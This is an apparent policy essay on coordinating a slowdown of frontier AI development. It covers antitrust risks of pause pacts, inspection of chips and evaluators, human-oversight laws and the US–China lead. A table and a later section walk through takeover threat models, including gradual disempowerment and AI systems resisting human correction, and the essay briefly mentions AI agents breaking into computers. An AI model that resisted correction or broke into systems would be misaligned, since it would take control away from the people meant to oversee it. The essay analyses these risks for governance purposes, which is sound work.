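Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They condemn a few kinds without considering any justification, including agreements to limit output, and a joint pause looks very much like one of these.

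The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. In the scheme that Alaga and Schuett proposed in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and the others hear of this and pause work on similar models. They resume once they have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. Felstead compares three versions of the scheme:

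- **Each developer decides for itself whether to pause.** This carries little antitrust risk because there is no agreement, but nothing except public pressure stops a developer from carrying on.
- **Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and orders the pauses.** This is easier to defend than a direct agreement, although one company's failed test still limits another's output.
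- **The developers sign a formal agreement with each other.** A court might condemn this outright.

The inspections and penalties that would make a promise credible to a rival would also help to prove in court that the companies had made a deal, so a more credible promise is riskier to sign. The companies may not be able to defend the deal on safety grounds. When an association of engineers banned competitive bidding and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, the US Supreme Court rejected the argument.

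European law leaves a little more room for cooperation. In a 2021 article on antitrust and AI, Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield concluded that some kinds of cooperation between developers could conflict with EU competition law, but that careful design could reduce the risk. The EU can permit a restrictive agreement that promotes technical progress, provided that consumers share the benefit and enough competition remains. But it punishes companies that agree to be less careful. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence*, carmakers received fines of about $1 billion after they agreed not to clean their exhaust gases better than the law required.

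On 18 September 2026, four paying users of AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow down. The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Amodei had written that some conversations between companies would need a narrow waiver from antitrust law, and two days later Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The plaintiffs present this as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). On their view, developers could slow down only independently, which Anthropic thinks could make the world less safe.

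AI companies then asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging" (Koenig, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, 7 October 2026). Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, questioned whether companies that wanted both more safety regulation and less antitrust law were sincere, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust: The Bounds of Safety Cooperation* (2026) still included debate over whether the companies needed an exemption at all.

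The companies may need less than they asked for. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told the companies, in effect, that they had described their plan badly and could have proposed writing safety protocols together, with slower releases as a side effect. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that an American law on joint research also gives partial protection.

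Antitrust law is therefore a fair reason for a developer not to sign a private pact with penalties, but not a reason to oppose a statute. Companies that stop because the law orders them to are not conspiring, so Felstead considers an act of Congress the cleanest solution, though in June he also thought it the least likely in the near term.

### How anyone would know who was cheating

An inspector would have to see a great deal to enforce Amodei's proposed wait before a company uses a new model to build the next one. Anthropic's own, shorter wait exempts safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Someone therefore has to judge whether each experiment is about safety or capability, and many are about both. For example, using a model to find out why its successor ignores instructions makes the successor both safer and more useful.

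Only someone inside the company could check this. Six researchers from METR have had employee-like access to new Claude models since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. But the evaluators may not be fully independent. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years, and that a co-founder of one of METR's funders now works at Anthropic. Amodei cites as a precedent the government supervisors who have long worked inside banks, but banks do not choose their supervisors.

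States trust each other less than companies do, so they would probably start by checking the hardware. Training a leading model takes a huge number of specialised chips, which come from very few factories. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city and are easy to see from space, but satellites can't show what the chips are doing. Under one proposal, chips would store occasional records of the model they are training, so that inspectors could later repeat a small part of the training and see whether the results match.

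*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, RAND, 2025) described six largely independent ways for states to check each other. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. A cheater would have to defeat several of these at once. But many of the technical devices did not yet exist or had not been tested against a determined opponent. Inspection could also leak secrets to a rival, which gives both sides a reason to limit it.

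Training is also hard to tell from ordinary use. A model now learns partly by attempting tasks repeatedly and receiving a score. On a device that only measures a chip's activity, those attempts may look much like a model answering customers.

Checking the hardware also becomes less effective as software improves. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,600 in four years. Inspectors could hardly miss a data centre with 100,000 chips, but one with 1,600 might fit inside an ordinary office building. The best models would presumably still need far more, so verification would work longest for agreements about those models.

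### Why adopters need a law

If ten companies were each 99% likely to sign a pact, independently of the others, all ten would sign about 90% of the time. With 1,000 companies, the chance would be about one in 23,000. A pact can survive a few refusals, but each company that refuses can take business from those that sign, and companies founded after the pact will not have signed it.

A law applies to companies whether or not they agree to it, and it changes how much money they lose by holding back. In the earlier example, human oversight raised a company's costs from $95 to $104.50 while the market price was $100. If every rival had to pay for the same oversight, the price could rise to $109.50 and the company would make its $5 profit again, although it would probably sell less. Foreign competitors could still undercut the company unless the law also applied to what they sold in the country.

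Such a law would be hard to write well. If it requires only that a person approve each decision, a company can pay one employee to approve 1,000 of them in an eight-hour day, which leaves less than half a minute for each. A useful audit would check how often reviewers reverse the AI's decisions, and would occasionally insert a bad decision to test whether they catch it. It would also matter whether the reviewers could do the work themselves, because people who have never chosen a supplier are unlikely to know when an AI has chosen the wrong one.

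The law could start with the decisions that are hardest to reverse and with the largest companies. That would keep the number of inspections manageable and spare small businesses an expense they might not be able to afford. The EU's postponed rules on human oversight similarly cover only high-risk uses.

### What the agreements of 2026 bind anyone to

In July 2026, employees of the leading developers published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for controlling the pace together. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, as Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

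*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the letter's signatory list from 28 July, contains 1,134 names, all but 18 of them from the competing companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. They include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Clark notes that Anthropic's chief executive also signed. The letter is good evidence that many people at these companies would prefer a joint slowdown to be possible, but weaker evidence that they would accept any particular one, because it doesn't specify how much to slow down or for how long.

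Amodei (2026) went further in September, proposing three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators in every leading company, limits on pace agreed among developers in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Anthropic committed only to the first. It could hardly have carried out the others alone, but it could have promised to adopt them if named rivals did.

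The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Attempt | What it contains | What it binds anyone to |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July | A request for tools to control the pace | Nothing |
| Amodei's three steps, September | Evaluators, then limits on pace at home, then talks abroad | Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit evaluators |
| White House accord, September | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company | Nothing that a court could enforce |
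| US–China dialogue, September | A channel for reporting AI incidents, and further talks | No limit on either country's AI |
| California's SB 53, since January | Published plans for preventing catastrophes, and reports of serious incidents | The largest developers must follow their own plans or risk a fine |
| Amodei's proposed law, November | Audits, evaluators, a 60- to 90-day wait and safety thresholds | Nothing unless it passes, though Anthropic now waits 14 days |

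Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Amodei says the accord encourages steps like his own proposal for evaluators. The accord could make a company that refuses an auditor look bad, but it doesn't require anyone to train models more slowly.

State laws are the only binding rules in the table, and they mainly require disclosure. New York's RAISE Act adds similar duties from January 2027. A company can obey such laws without slowing down, and it largely writes its own plan. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy separately, and he fears that less careful companies could easily write risk reports that satisfy an auditor and reveal little. Still, a state that can demand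 honest records has part of what it would need to enforce a limit on pace later.

A federal law might have a better chance in the Congress elected in November 2026, which will have a Democratic majority, but President Trump can veto it. In September, he rejected the idea of slowing down. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further than Amodei and ban superintelligent AI permanently.

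### The case against slowing down

Some people reject all of this because they think a slowdown would help the wrong people. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said a regulator would leave AI models waiting in long queues for approval and "handicap the U.S. relative to China", according to Fortune (2026). The queues might be short if the rules covered only a few leading models a year. China is a harder problem, because American law can't slow a Chinese developer and Chinese commentators don't trust the offer of joint restraint. The state newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's development and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. That suspicion is easy to understand, since Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while also keeping advanced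 chips out of the country.

Others see such an agreement as a cartel. The American Conservative argues that heavy regulation would crush new companies that can't afford the lawyers. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse but suggests another way to organise safety talks. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely but opposes letting the companies police themselves, especially the one Karpf thinks is winning. These are strong objections to letting a few executives set the pace in private, but much weaker objections to a public law that applies only to the largest developers. Even for such a law, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, asks who would control the officials with the power to stop a model.

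Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued that companies have a strong reason to make their AI behave, because customers won't buy a dangerous product. That is often true when the customer is the one who gets hurt. But Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in the test that led to the attack. In the gradual stories, customers are delighted with the products for years, so they give companies no reason to stop.

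A slowdown would also delay whatever good AI could do. Amodei says his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Anyone who thinks a loss of human control is very unlikely could reasonably reject that delay.

### Too early to know, too late to change

David Collingridge described the general problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they can't tell what harm it will do. By the time they can tell, industries and daily life depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, an early British commission on the motor car thought the worst problem was the dust cars threw up from untarred roads.

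Each of the gradual stories moves through this dilemma:

| Story and stage | What people know | Who would have to agree | How dependent people are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy story, early | Some measures are misleading, and people can see which | Whoever sets each measure | Little |
| Proxy story, middle | Results look good, but few people can check them | Many companies and public bodies | People need AI to understand how society works |
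| Proxy story, late | People disagree about whether anything is wrong | Most of society, against resistance from AI systems | Almost completely |
| Production web, early | The new software raises profits | A few software companies and their first customers | Little, since managers can still do their jobs |
| Production web, middle | Regulators can't tell how the companies produce so much | Thousands of companies, and the countries competing to host them | Heavily, since most of those companies' workers have left |
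| Production web, late | Everyone knows that the companies threaten human survival | An agreement among people no longer helps | For food, water and other basic needs |
| Gradual disempowerment, early | AI is replacing some work, but the economy still needs people | Leading states, and the companies they regulate | Moderately |
| Gradual disempowerment, middle | People are richer but make fewer of the decisions | Most states and large companies | Heavily, through payments from AI profits |
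| Gradual disempowerment, late | People struggle to afford land and energy | People have too little power left to enforce an agreement | Almost completely |

Kulveit and colleagues present the middle and late stages of their account as a milder and a more extreme outcome, so the decline could stop at the milder one. They suggest labour's share of the economy as a rough warning sign. In America, wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60% of the economy for over a century, and in their account that share falls towards zero. But the share could also fall because a few people own most of the machines, so a fall would not by itself show that humans were losing control.

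*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* gives the clearest case of people recognizing a danger too late. In the middle of the story, nobody can win a lawsuit against the automated companies, because antitrust law requires harm to consumers and the companies are selling them excellent goods at very low prices. By the time everyone agrees about the danger, the companies control what people need to live. Adopters would have needed to reach an agreement before the managers left, when the evidence of danger was much weaker.

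Collingridge recommended choices that are easy to reverse, because he did not think people could escape the dilemma by predicting harm better. For a company, this might mean keeping enough trained people to take over from the AI and practising the handover once a year. A government could require hospitals and power companies to do this without first proving that AI will take control of the economy, since the preparation would also help after an ordinary software failure.

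An agreement can also come too early to be useful. In 2023, an open letter asked all AI developers to stop training their most powerful models for six months, and none did. Amodei thinks a pause then would have made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His argument applies more to research on AI models than to laws or inspections, which take years to prepare and could have benefited from the extra time.

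### How quickly new parties arrive

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computers, and its developer can't take it back. So a capability that three companies control in January may be available to thousands of others by May. The three companies would have to agree to keep it out of use before then, because afterwards it would take a law that applied to everyone with enough chips to run the model.

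The number of parties needed for an agreement on pace grows more slowly, because building a better model takes much more money and skill than running one. But the developers of open models would soon matter. If they kept up their speed, they would close the gap in about four months if the leaders stopped completely, or eight if the leaders continued at half speed. Both figures are probably too low, since open developers learn a lot from the leaders and might slow down without them.

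Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability. Yet he says American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker. If a 90-day wait delayed every generation of models by the full 90 days and China's developers didn't slow down, a six-month lead would disappear after two generations. A 12-month lead with a 60-day wait would last six generations. A purely American slowdown of a year or more would therefore require either lengthening the lead, which is one purpose of the chip restrictions, or accepting that China may catch up. Mowshowitz believes the lead is larger, which would allow more time if he is right.

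### What is still possible

An agreement among American developers looked possible in December 2026, at least for a delay of a few months. There were few developers, most of their leaders had said they supported a slower pace, and evaluators were already working inside some of the companies. The developers had also seen warning signs while society could still manage without their newest models, which is better than Collingridge would have expected. But they needed a law or a waiver to make the agreement enforceable, and the administration wanted neither. Google had also released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, although its AI chief had endorsed Amodei's proposals. As open models improve, more companies would have to take part.

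Adopters have more time. If the share of American businesses using AI kept rising as fast as in the latest Census figures, it would pass half in late 2029, and most of those businesses would still employ people who understood the work. A legislature could require human control now without making businesses rebuild lost expertise, but almost nobody is demanding it. The accidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into computers, gave voters little reason to worry about a company that has quietly stopped reviewing its contracts.

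An agreement between states on pace was the furthest from being ready, although only two countries would have to start it. A channel for reporting incidents might stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but the inspection of chips and data centres was still mostly a research project. Nuclear arms control, which Fortune (2026) mentions as a model, is an encouraging precedent for a late agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, when each already had more than enough to destroy the other. They could still do so because people ran both governments and missile silos are hard to hide from satellites. AI could weaken both conditions within a few years, so the two countries starting an AI agreement would do well to build and test the means of inspection before they agree on what to limit.
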